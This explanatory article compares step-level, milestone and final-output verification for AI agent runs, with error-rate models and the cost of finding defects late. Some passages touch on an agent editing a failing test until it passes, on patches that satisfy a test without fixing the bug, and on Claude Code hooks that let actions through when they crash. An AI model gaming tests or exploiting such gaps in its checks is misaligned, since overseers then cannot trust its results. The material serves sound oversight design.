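# Where to check a long AI agent run: every step, milestones or only the final output

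## Agent runs, checks and the three places to put them

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. Given a task, it chooses an action such as searching files or running a command, reads the result and chooses again, until it judges the task finished. Later actions build on earlier results, so a mistake can spread and compound, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* warns. The options are to check every action, check at a few points between stages, or check only the finished result. Checks take time and money, but mistakes found late waste both.

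### One run, step by step

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) sketch a small example. A bug in a software project makes timestamps lose their timezone offset, the part (such as +02:00) that gives the difference from universal time. The agent gets the code repository, the bug report, a test that fails now and should pass after the fix, and a suite of older tests that must keep passing. The fix requires changing two files: the serializer, which turns a timestamp into text, and the parser, which reads that text back.

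An agent run is one attempt at this task, from the instruction to the final output. The agent might search the repository for "timestamp", open the serializer, edit it, run its tests, do the same for the parser, and finish with a message reporting a fix. Each of these is a step, meaning one action and its result. For the search, the result is a list of matching files.

The full record of the steps is the trajectory. Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-VERIFIER*, write it as

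$$\tau = (q, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, \ldots, a_T, o_T).$$

Here $q$ is the task, $a_t$ is the action at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the agent observes afterwards. Real runs are longer than the sketch above. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks from real Python projects, the two models tested averaged about 46 and 42 steps.

A check is any test of this work that can accept or reject it, and the verifier is whatever carries out the check. After a rejection, it helps to have a saved state, which is a stored copy of the run. Returning to it is a rollback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, saves the state of the code before each user prompt, and the user can restore the files, the conversation or both. According to Anthropic, these copies cover edits the agent makes with its file-editing tools, but leave out changes made by shell commands and most edits by subagents (helper agents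 that the main one starts). If the agent had rewritten the parser with a search-and-replace command in the shell, a rollback would leave the rewrite in place.

### The three placements

**Checking every step**, or step-level verification, means testing individual steps during the run. In the timestamp example, Afoud and Wu check that each edit's patch applies, the file parses, and the tests covering that edit pass. If the serializer edit has a syntax error, its check finds the error immediately and shows which edit caused it. But suppose both edits pass their checks, and three older tests elsewhere in the project now fail because they still expect timestamps in the old format. The per-edit checks miss this fault because it only appears when the parts are combined.

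The timestamp case is hypothetical, but the same authors saw this kind of failure in a real run, on a trivia question that took several lookups. The agent had to find the son of the Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a certain continent for England. Its second lookup returned the wrong navigator, and the third built on that and returned James Cook. The chain as a whole was useless, but every step passed its check because every answer was non-empty, of the right type and present in a retrieved paragraph.

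**Milestones.** A milestone gate is a check between stages that the work must pass before the run continues. Here the natural place for one is after both edits, and the check is the rest of the test suite, which reveals the three failures. Since each edit had already passed alone, the problem is probably that the two files use different timestamp formats. But the gate can't catch mistakes while a stage is under way, so if the agent misread the bug report at its third step, it may work from that misreading until it reaches the gate.

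**End-of-task verification** checks only the finished output. SWE-bench Verified scores agents this way, and a fix passes only if it repairs the failing tests without breaking the existing ones. Such a check would find the same three broken tests that the milestone gate found, but later, when the agent may have built further changes on top of them. Unlike the earlier checks, it can compare the whole result with the original request. For the timestamp bug, that includes checking whether the patch fixes the bug or only passes the test that came with the bug report.

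A final check can still fail if it examines the wrong thing. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. An agent may end a run by reporting that it booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. Similarly, an agent's report that it fixed a bug doesn't prove that the code in the repository is fixed. Checking only the repository will also miss anything the agent did outside it.

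These placements can be combined. There is also a middle way between checking all steps and checking none, called selective verification, which applies step-level checks only to chosen steps. Zou and colleagues set $g_t = 1$ for a step that gets the extra scrutiny and $g_t = 0$ for one that does not, so that the share of steps checked is

$$c = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t.$$

Checking every step gives $c = 1$. Three checks in a 46-step run give a $c$ of about 0.065.

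In their work, "verification" means choosing between actions rather than accepting or rejecting them. The agent proposes several candidate actions, the verifier scores them, and the agent carries out the highest-scoring one. This is useful but weaker than a check that can reject every candidate, because if all the candidates are bad, the agent still carries out a bad one.

### Before the action, after the step, after the run

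Placement determines which work is checked, but the timing of each check is a separate decision. A verifier can check a step before the action takes effect, using the history and the proposed action $a_t$, or afterwards, when it also has the result $o_t$. The result is often the most informative part, but by then it is too late to prevent the action.

Claude Code, for example, lets users attach hooks, which are checks or other routines that it starts automatically at fixed points. Anthropic describes a hook that runs before a tool call and can deny it, for instance when a shell command would delete a whole directory tree. This hook can also change the command or ask the user to decide. A different hook runs after a tool call has succeeded. It can send feedback to the model or replace the output that the model reads, but it can't take back files already written or network requests already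 sent, so a check has to run before the call to prevent an action that nobody can undo.

A third hook runs when the agent finishes responding. It can send the agent back to work and give a reason, but by default Claude Code ends the turn after eight such returns in a row with no tool call in between. Claude Code also has something close to a milestone gate. When the agent marks a task on its list as complete, a hook can run the tests and keep the task open if they fail.

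On most of these events, if a hook crashes or has a mistyped path, Claude Code goes ahead with the action unless the user has set the hook to block on failure. Anyone relying on a hook as a safety check should first test it on an action it ought to refuse.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, divides the timing of checks differently. "Pre-execution" verification checks a complete plan before any of it runs. "Runtime" verification tests each action just before it executes, or at most a few steps ahead. "Post-hoc" verification examines the full record afterwards, when it can inform an audit but can't prevent harm. Checking whole plans was the most common approach, with 15 studies, but most of those need a finite workflow laid out in advance. A bug-fixing agent rarely has one, because which file it edits depends on what its search finds.

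### Code, models and people as verifiers

Checks by code are the cheapest. They test for a definite result, such as whether a patch applies or a test passes. Anthropic lists speed, objectivity and reproducibility among their strengths, but notes that they can reject valid work that takes an unexpected form. For example, a test that requires "+02:00" will fail a patch that writes "+0200", even if the bug report would allow either. Code checks also miss any fault that nobody wrote a condition for, and Afoud and Wu point out that a deterministic check gives repeatable results but not necessarily correct ones.

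A second language model can judge questions that are hard to settle with a fixed rule, such as whether the patch fixes the bug or only makes the test pass. It can handle open-ended work and nuance, but it costs more than a code check, may give different verdicts on the same patch, and must be calibrated against human judgement. Human review is the standard for that calibration, but it is slow and expensive. A person may also know facts that aren't in the repository. For the timestamp bug, a maintainer might know that another team's software still reads the old format.

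Some checks made by a model judge can be moved into code. In Afoud and Wu's pilot of 47 runs, a model judge caught an agent submitting a literal placeholder as its answer after all seven code checks on answers had passed it. Adding an eighth code check for this error took three lines. They advise using a model judge while building the system, turning the errors it repeatedly catches into code checks, and keeping the model at run time for questions of meaning. The pilot was tiny and involved one small model, but the advice makes sense on cost alone.

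### Catch rate and false alarm rate

Verifiers of every kind sometimes accept faulty work and reject sound work. In a hypothetical example, a verifier examines 100 finished patches, 20 of which are faulty.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patches | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Sound patches | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 23 | 77 | 100 |

The catch rate is the share of faulty work that the verifier rejects, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The false alarm rate is the share of sound work that it rejects, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Both rates are needed because a verifier that rejected everything would have a 100% catch rate but also a 100% false alarm rate.

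How far a designer can trust a rejection depends on how common faults are, as well as on both rates. In the table, 15 of the 23 rejections are correct. If only 4 of the 100 patches were faulty, the same verifier would reject about 3 of them and nearly 10 sound ones, so most of its rejections would be wrong.

False alarms also add up when checks are frequent. If a run has 46 steps, all of them sound, and each is checked with a 10% false alarm rate, the expected number of false alarms is 4.6. If false alarms occur independently, the chance of having none is $0.9^{46}$, which is under 1%. With a 1% false alarm rate, that chance rises to about 63%. So a verifier that works well enough for checking one finished patch may raise too many false alarms to be usable on every step.

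### Where the question came from

The comparison between steps and outcomes began in research on what kind of feedback to use when training models to do mathematics. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared models trained on final answers with models trained on worked steps, using grade-school word problems. It measured how often the final answer was wrong, and how often a solution with the right final answer contained wrong steps.

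The two approaches had similar error rates on final answers, 23.5% for answer-based training and 22.3% for step-based training, but their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with correct answers, 19.8% of those from the answer-trained model contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% of those from the step-trained model. In one solution with a wrong step, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the correct answer of 12 face masks. Adding a reward model, a second model trained to score solutions, greatly reduced the rate of bad reasoning. This was true even of an outcome reward model, which learns only from whether final answers are right. Its scores agreed with human labels on the steps more often (85%) than with the answer labels it was trained on (77%).

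Six months later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) found a clearer advantage for checking steps. The researchers used harder, competition-style problems and far more human feedback, about 800,000 labels on individual steps. They trained a process reward model, which scores each step, and used it to pick the best of many solutions to each problem. It picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the test problems and beat the outcome reward model at every number of solutions they tried. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model scored 72.9% and the outcome model 63.8%. The researchers attributed the difference from the earlier result mostly to scale, since a little step feedback and a lot of answer feedback also performed about equally in their own data.

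Lightman and colleagues kept the model that wrote the solutions fixed, let it finish, and then used the process reward model's step scores, multiplied together, to score each complete solution. In an agent run, that would be a check at the end that uses the steps, so the result doesn't prove that agents should have every step checked as they run. Uesato and colleagues briefly tried something closer to step-level verification, choosing among candidates after each step instead of among full solutions, and final-answer error rose by 1–2%.

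An agent's actions also differ from steps in a mathematical solution because they can alter files or send messages, and the results shape what the agent does next. A solver can discard a bad line of algebra with no effect outside the page. Mathematics is also unusual in that wrong steps tend to lead to wrong answers. Uesato and colleagues expected feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes to diverge more in other fields, where bad behaviour can improve the score. For example, an agent might edit a failing test until it passes. Lightman and colleagues wrote that nobody yet knew how far their result would apply beyond mathematics.

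Uesato and colleagues' rule of thumb is one part of the early work that does transfer fairly well. Feedback on outcomes suits tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and feedback on the process suits the rest. For the timestamp bug, the choice depends heavily on how much of the intended behaviour the tests cover.

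## Estimating how errors build up over a run

Deciding where to check a run requires an estimate of how often runs go wrong, and when. The simplest estimate treats a run as a chain in which every link has to hold. If a task needs $N$ steps, and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$ whatever happens at the others, then

$$\Pr(\text{all } N \text{ steps right}) = p^N.$$

If the chance of getting each step right is $p = 0.99$, the chance of getting 100 steps right is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that the chance falls below one half at 69 steps. A bug-fixing run of 46 steps has a 63% chance of being right throughout, and raising that chance to 90% would take a $p$ of about 0.998.

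Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to give the longest task that an agent can finish with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing a 69-step run successfully. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance over 693 steps. The improvement looks tiny on a test of single steps, but it allows runs ten times as long with the same chance of success.

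The formula assumes that every step must be right, that the chance of error stays the same throughout a run and across tasks, that one error doesn't make another more likely, and that the agent never repairs anything. None of these assumptions is exactly true. An agent looking for the timestamp bug can open the wrong file, close it and lose only a little time. Even $N$ isn't fixed, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into one of eighty, as Wang and colleagues note. So if the longer runs in a log fail more often, part of the reason may be that repeated failures made them longer.

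### Does the chance of failure change during a run?

The hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given point, given no failure so far. If $\lambda_t$ is the hazard rate at step $t$, the chance of getting through $N$ steps is

$$S_N = \prod_{t=1}^{N}(1-\lambda_t),$$

and $p^N$ is the special case in which $\lambda_t$ is always $1-p$.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, argued that a good starting assumption was a constant hazard rate, meaning a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a person. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly technical, and measured each task's length by how long it took people. Ord found that a constant hazard rate fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more parameter. Under this assumption, each agent has a half-life, the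 task length at which it succeeds half the time, and doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about a seventieth as long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, had a half-life of 59 minutes. A constant hazard rate predicts that it would succeed 80% of the time on 19-minute tasks, while METR's estimate for the same success rate was 15 minutes.

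A constant hazard rate didn't fit people's results so well. Their success rate was about 50% at an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual success rate was still above 20%.

In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, which gives the chance of success on a task of length $t$ as

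$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/\lambda)^k\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a scale (not the hazard rate above) and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls as the task goes on if $k < 1$, and rises if $k > 1$. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* puts $k$ near 0.6 for most agents and near 0.37 for people. The estimate was below 1 for every model, and Ord found this consistency persuasive.

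The difference matters most far from the 50% mark. Suppose that an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks. The formula then gives:

| Shape $k$ | Success on an eight-hour task | Task length for 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant hazard) | 0.4% | 52 seconds |
| 0.6 (typical agent) | 9% | 3 seconds |
| 0.37 (people) | 22% | 0.04 seconds |

A lower $k$ is better for long tasks and worse for short ones. No useful task takes 0.04 seconds, so that figure mostly shows how far the formula is being extrapolated. METR's log-logistic curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a task length at 99% reliability that is about twenty times as long. Ord leans towards the Weibull but concludes that lengths at 99% reliability are "deeply uncertain". Much useful work needs at least that reliability, and neither curve gives a designer a sound estimate of how long such tasks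 can be.

The average hazard rate can fall as runs proceed even if no individual run becomes safer, so a $k$ of 0.6 doesn't justify fewer checks towards the end. Each task in METR's set has one length, so the curve is based on comparing short tasks with long ones, not on following runs from start to finish. Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a 0.1% chance of failure at each step, and half are hard, with a 2% chance. At the first step the average hazard rate is about 1%. After 100 steps most of the hard runs have failed and 87% of the survivors are easy ones, so the average has fallen to about 0.3%, although the chance of failure per step hasn't changed for either kind of task.

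Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), Zhao works out how much it matters. In a model where tasks differ in difficulty, a fitted Weibull shape of 0.6 shows only that the shape within a task is at least 0.6, so the hazard rate within a task could be falling, constant or rising.

Repeated runs of the same task help separate the two explanations because they show how much of the variation lies between tasks. In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found signs of a rising hazard rate for all five of the strongest models in the older data release, and for three of the five models that could be tested the same way in the newer one. But this analysis also requires assuming that the opening steps of a long task are no harder than the same steps in a short one.

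Zhao tested that assumption on chains of simple arithmetic, where the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when that was the whole task, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. The main cause seems to have been the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had a gap of more than 30 percentage points between the 48-step and 96-step versions. So the assumption can be badly wrong, and the apparent rise in METR's data may be partly because long tasks are harder from the start.

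If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of getting 48 steps right is the square of the chance of getting 24 right. In Zhao's first arithmetic experiment, the 48-step success rate was on average about 50 percentage points below that square, so errors came faster in the second half on at least some chains. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to that of a short task. This suggests that splitting a run at a verified point may help, though arithmetic without tools is very different from agent work. A constant hazard rate is still a reasonable baseline for planning, and there is no good evidence for checking less carefully late in a run.

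### Errors that lead to more errors

A model's error rate could rise over a run because the record it has to read gets longer, or because that record contains mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

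Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of making no mistakes over 15 turns. The researchers then rewrote each model's earlier answers to contain a chosen share of errors, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more errors to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models lost much less accuracy with length, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but their accuracy still fell when the history contained errors.

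Qwen3 models that think before answering were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that these models work on each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. Showing other models only the last few turns also helped, but that works only when the task doesn't depend on anything older. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers gave mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while rechecking.

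Most current agents use models that reason, so self-conditioning in its pure form may matter less than it did in 2025. But an agent's mistakes also persist outside its earlier answers. A wrong edit stays in the repository, and a false assumption in a plan will guide later steps even if the agent thinks carefully about each one. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three more realistic benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are rough because it is often debatable whether a step in such a task was correct.

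Wang and colleagues also cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, where 90.5% of GPT-4's edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. The first failure may not explain all of that drop, because a file that is hard to edit once is probably hard to edit again. The experiments with planted errors are stronger evidence of cause, because the researchers chose where to put the errors.

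### Errors that agents repair

Agents can also repair their errors, which counteracts the buildup, but it is hard to determine how often they do. In *ReflectPO*, Li and Cai (2026) ran Qwen3-8B normally on two sets of multi-turn tool tasks, then had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, mark every explicit error and decide whether the agent later recovered from it.

| | BFCL-v3 | τ²-bench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
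| Runs with at least one error | 79.4% | 96.0% | 83.7% |
| Steps with an error | 16.3% | 28.7% | 19.5% |
| Erroneous steps later recovered | 19.2% | 17.5% | 18.7% |
| Runs with errors in which all were corrected | 18.0% | 3.4% | 14.2% |

The 8-billion-parameter model recovered from fewer than one error in five. It is far weaker than the models behind most serious agents, and another model assigned the labels, so these figures shouldn't be used as defaults for larger models.

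Stronger models don't necessarily recover well from errors either. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested six computer-use agents, which operate ordinary software through its screen. Each took over its own failed runs partway through, without a hint that anything was wrong. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9% of tasks from a clean start but recovered only 12.0% of the failed runs. High-level mistakes produced no error message and went unnoticed for a median of 17 steps.

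*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) includes a manual analysis of 36 command-line tasks, in which 39–44% of the successful runs contained an error that the agent had noticed and repaired. The formula $p^N$ would count all of those runs as failures.

These results conflict less than they appear to. Whether a run fails or succeeds depends by definition on whether repair worked, so neither group alone gives the overall repair rate. The kind of error also matters. A command line usually reports a failed command at once, while a wrong choice in a spreadsheet may produce nothing unusual on the screen. Similarly, *ASIWorld* (2026), a test in a simulated survival world, found that most agents eventually got past explicit errors, often after much trial and error, but lost track of details when no error message prompted them. Checks are therefore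 most useful where the environment doesn't signal errors.

### Errors that spread between agents

When several agents share a task, one agent can build on another's mistake. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations. By their measure, calculated from the text of the runs, teams of agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times relative to a single agent. Teams with a coordinating agent that reviewed the others' work before combining it amplified errors 4.4 times.

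The 17.2 figure is a poor guide to how often a team will fail, because error amplification did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency. Average success was 46.6% for single agents, 46.3% for coordinated teams and 37.0% for teams whose agents worked separately. Teams whose agents checked one another made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average. Overall, though, this checking only roughly offset the loss in success from using a team, and a coordinated team took nearly four times as many turns as a single agent.

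### A model with errors, repairs and failures

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a small model that makes room for repair. At any step a run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that might still be put right) or irreversibly failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$ per step. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$, fails for good with probability $b$, and otherwise stays as it is. If $C_t$ is the chance that the run is clean after $t$ steps and $D_t$ the chance that it is contaminated, one more step gives

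$$C_{t+1} = (1-q)\,C_t + r\,D_t, \qquad D_{t+1} = q\,C_t + (1-r-b)\,D_t.$$

Whatever is left over is the chance that the run has failed. Starting from $C_0 = 1$ and $D_0 = 0$ and repeating the calculation $N$ times gives the chances after $N$ steps. With $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, the values that Wang and colleagues use, a run that starts clean has these chances after 100 steps:

| Recovery rate $r$ | Not yet failed | Clean |
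|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 64% | 58% |

The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, but raising the recovery rate from 0 to 0.25 makes a clean finish about twelve times as likely.

A short calculation shows why. Given enough time, a contaminated run ends in failure rather than repair with probability $b/(r+b)$, so a clean run picks up fatal errors at a rate of about

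$$q \times \frac{b}{r+b}$$

per step. Without repair, that is 3%. With $r = 0.05$ it is 1.5%, the same as if the agent made half as many errors and repaired none. With $r = 0.25$ it is 0.5%. For a designer who can't improve the model, $r$ is the number to work on, since a check that finds an error and gets it fixed raises $r$ directly.

The values are illustrative, and the model is optimistic in some ways. It assumes an old error is as likely to be repaired as a new one, although later work may by then depend on it. It also leaves out self-conditioning and false alarms that lead an agent to "fix" sound work. Because $r$ is a chance per step, it isn't comparable with Li and Cai's recovery rate, which is the share of errors the agent ever recovers from. If 19% of errors end in repair and $b$ is 0.05, then $r$ is only about 0.012.

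### Estimating the rates from logs

Published error rates come from particular models and tasks, so a team with its own logs should estimate rates from those logs instead. The team should first label a sample of runs, marking each step where an error enters and each step where the agent corrects one. A model can do most of the labelling if a person checks some of its labels. The labeller needs to see the whole run, because an error often enters long before its effects show, as Wang and colleagues found in the 95 failed runs they studied. The sample should include successes and failures in their natural proportions.

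The hazard rate at each step shows whether errors become more or less common as runs go on. It is the number of runs that make their first error at that step divided by the number that reached the step without one. If 200 runs reach step 10 without an error and 6 of them make their first error there, the hazard rate at step 10 is 3%. Runs that end without an error are counted up to their last step and then dropped, which statisticians call censoring. Leaving these runs out entirely would make the agent look worse than it is.

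Late steps usually have few runs left, so a regression may give steadier estimates. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses one for a different event, the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends its run:

$$\operatorname{logit}(h_i(t)) = \alpha_t + X_i^{T}\beta.$$

Here $h_i(t)$ is the hazard rate for run $i$ at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ lets the rate vary from step to step, and $X_i$ holds features of the run such as the model or the type of task. The same regression works for first errors.

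Neither method removes the problem of mixed difficulty, because hard tasks still drop out early. Zhao's remedy is to run each task several times and record whether each run is still correct at two fixed steps, one twice as far along as the other. Suppose that 6 of 8 runs of a task are correct at step 20, and 3 of 8 at step 40. The chance that two different, randomly chosen runs are both correct at step 20 is $(6 \times 5)/(8 \times 7)$, or 0.54. With a constant hazard rate, the share correct at step 40 should be about the same, but it is 0.38. One task proves little, but if the share at step 40 is clearly lower than the paired chance at step 20 when both are averaged over many tasks, errors are coming faster in the second half on at least some of them.

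The three-state model requires only counts from labelled runs. Suppose these runs contain 4,000 clean steps, at which 80 errors enter, and 800 contaminated steps, at which the agent repairs 48 errors and 32 become irreversible. Then $q = 80/4000 = 0.02$, $r = 48/800 = 0.06$ and $b = 32/800 = 0.04$. A 46-step run with these rates has a 63% chance of ending clean. The error rate alone gives $0.98^{46}$, or 39%. The average $r$ may hide a repair rate near zero for errors that produced no message, so it is worth calculating $r$ separately for errors with and without one.

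High reliability takes a lot of data to establish. If 300 independent runs all succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. With only 30 runs, all successful, the rate could be almost 10%.

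## Estimating what it costs to find an error late

A designer needs to know how often errors occur and how much more an error costs the longer it goes unnoticed. Software engineers have debated a version of the second question for fifty years. There is only weak evidence, at least before a product reaches its users, for the usual claim that a defect costs far more to fix the later it is found, often a hundred times more.

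### Boehm's curve

The claim that errors cost more to correct the later a project finds them goes back to Barry Boehm, an engineer at the aerospace company TRW, who made it in a 1976 article and again in the 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. Boehm (1983), in *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering*, restates it with a chart in which the cost of correcting an error climbs steeply from the requirements phase through design, coding and testing to operation. Boehm attributed the increase to rework. A project that finds a requirements mistake after writing the code has to change and retest a large stock of designs, code, documentation and training material.

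The data came from large systems built in the 1970s at IBM, TRW, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) reports that the cost of fixing an error in these systems rose about a hundredfold even before delivery. The cost rose less steeply in Boehm's data on small projects. Nobody can now check the hundredfold figure, because the original sources didn't publish their individual data points and two of them leave it unclear whether "cost" means hours of work or money.

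Boehm later softened the claim. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, Boehm and Basili (2001) wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times as expensive as one during requirements and design, but that the ratio is closer to 5 to 1 for small, noncritical systems. They added that good architecture lowers the ratio even in large systems, because it confines most fixes to small modules. McConnell (2001) still held that this rise in cost is inherent in software work, and cited Hughes Aircraft data showing that requirements defects took ten times as much effort to correct during system testing as during requirements analysis.

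Much of the other evidence is weaker than it looks. Menzies and colleagues searched the literature and found only nine sources with data from real projects, including the four behind Boehm's curve. A table in a 2004 report on NASA projects listed nine entries as studies of the effect, but only Boehm's book drew on project data, and four of the others were invented examples. *Rubric*, a set of notes on factual claims in software engineering, found that the IBM institute often cited for another set of ratios was a corporate training programme, not a research body.

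### A test on 171 projects

Menzies and colleagues then tested the claim on 171 commercial projects from 2006 to 2014, including banking systems, engineering tools and medical devices. Most projects were small or medium-sized. The median team had six people, and the median length was 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, a method from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Developers using it log their working time in minutes and record every defect that was not caught in the phase that introduced it.

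The researchers measured delay as the gap between the phase in which a defect entered and the phase in which someone removed it. For the cost, they took all the time the team spent on the review or test that removed the defect, and divided it by the number of defects removed there. The result covers finding the defect, fixing it and checking the fix. These are the median minutes per defect:

| Phase in which the defect entered | Earliest check with enough data | Integration test | System test |
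|---|---|---|---|
| Before development | 10 | 15 | 11 |
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Coding | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Only one increase in fix time passed the researchers' statistical tests. Defects from the planning phase took a median of 24 minutes each to fix in unit testing, compared with 8 minutes in a requirements review. There was no larger increase than this threefold one, either in the medians or at the 90th percentile. Menzies and colleagues concluded that they had no evidence for the effect.

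Delay may still make defects slower to fix. In every row of the table, a defect took 1.4 to 2.5 times as long to fix in integration testing as at the earliest check. Fix times varied so much that the statistical tests could easily have missed a modest increase, and the researchers were looking for a large one.

The study's main limitation is that every project used the same development process, which is designed to reduce risk early. Teams that choose it may be unusually disciplined, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that developed it. The data stop before delivery, so they don't cover the hundredfold cost that Boehm and Basili described for fixes made afterward.

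Derek Jones did find a modest rise in his 2021 Shape of Code blog post, *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake*, which plots about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project in the CESAW dataset. Fix time grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases between mistake and detection, so a defect found four phases later took about twice as long to fix as one found one phase later. The model treats all neighbouring phases as equally far apart, but Jones doubts that a better one would remove the upward trend. A doubling is within the range of the table above, so the two analyses are fairly easy to reconcile. Jones adds that early detection has its own costs, and that some coding mistakes only appear when people put the parts together.

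Capers Jones (2021) points out in *Software Quality Metrics* that fixed costs can make late defects look more expensive than they are. Suppose a test suite takes ten hours to write and run. If it finds 50 defects, that is 12 minutes per defect. If earlier checks have left only five to find, it is two hours per defect, although each repair takes no longer than before. Menzies and colleagues' measure is also biased towards showing a rise for late defects, so their failure to find a large rise is more convincing. A team studying its own agents can avoid this bias by recording the cost of running a check separately from the cost of repairing what it finds.

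### Four costs of finding an agent's error late

An agent may plan, write and test a change within minutes, so Boehm's phases have no close equivalent in an agent run. Boehm's explanation does carry over, because an agent's later steps also depend on its earlier ones. The cost of late discovery has four parts:

| Cost | What it covers | Compared with a human project |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work | Steps the agent has to do again | Usually cheaper |
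| Diagnosis | Finding out what went wrong, and where | Cheaper or dearer |
| Dependent work | Later work that has to change because it builds on the error | Often dearer |
| Outside effects | Messages, payments and other changes that a rollback doesn't reach | Often dearer |

Repeating an agent's steps takes computing time rather than weeks of paid staff work. A full record of the agent's steps, which few human projects have, should make an error easier to diagnose, but the person reading it didn't do the work and may not know why the agent made a choice. The work that depends on an error and the error's effects outside the run can grow quickly, because an agent can do a lot before anyone checks. These comparisons rest mostly on reasoning, since the studies of agents below count wasted steps and failed stages but don't estimate their cost.

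The first and third costs can overlap. If the agent restarts from before the error and redoes everything after it, the new work replaces whatever depended on the mistake. Dependent work is a separate cost when the team wants to keep some of the later work, or when other people have already started using it.

### When errors start, lock in and become visible

How much work a late discovery wastes depends on how early the error occurs and how long it stays hidden. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures both on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. It covers 1,794 runs on 89 tasks, and 1,184 of those runs failed. The runs used three agent programs and seven models, mostly from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, then two people reviewed every failed run and decided the final labels.

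The annotators marked three points in each failed run: the decisive error, which determined the failure; the point after which the agent never recovered, which the researchers call lock-in; and the first visible sign of trouble. The median run was 27 steps long. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12 and the first visible sign at about step 16.

Within a run, the median gap between the error and lock-in was only one step. The median error and the median lock-in are five steps apart, but they usually come from different runs, so their difference isn't the typical number of steps an agent has to recover. In 39% of failed runs, lock-in came at the same step as the error. In another 44%, it came at least three steps later, and in 239 runs it came more than ten steps later.

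In one run, an error stayed hidden for 21 steps. GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository, but its command to enter the repository failed at step 2 without any message. The agent assumed the command had worked and began building in the wrong directory. The annotators put lock-in at step 6. The first sign of the error came at step 23, when git reported that the directory was not a repository.

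Lock-in describes only what the agent did, so an error may still be fixable after it. Here, someone who read git's message at step 23 could probably have moved the finished pages into the repository. The one-step gap therefore applies to agents working without outside help. A check that tells the agent what is wrong may still work after lock-in, though the researchers didn't test this.

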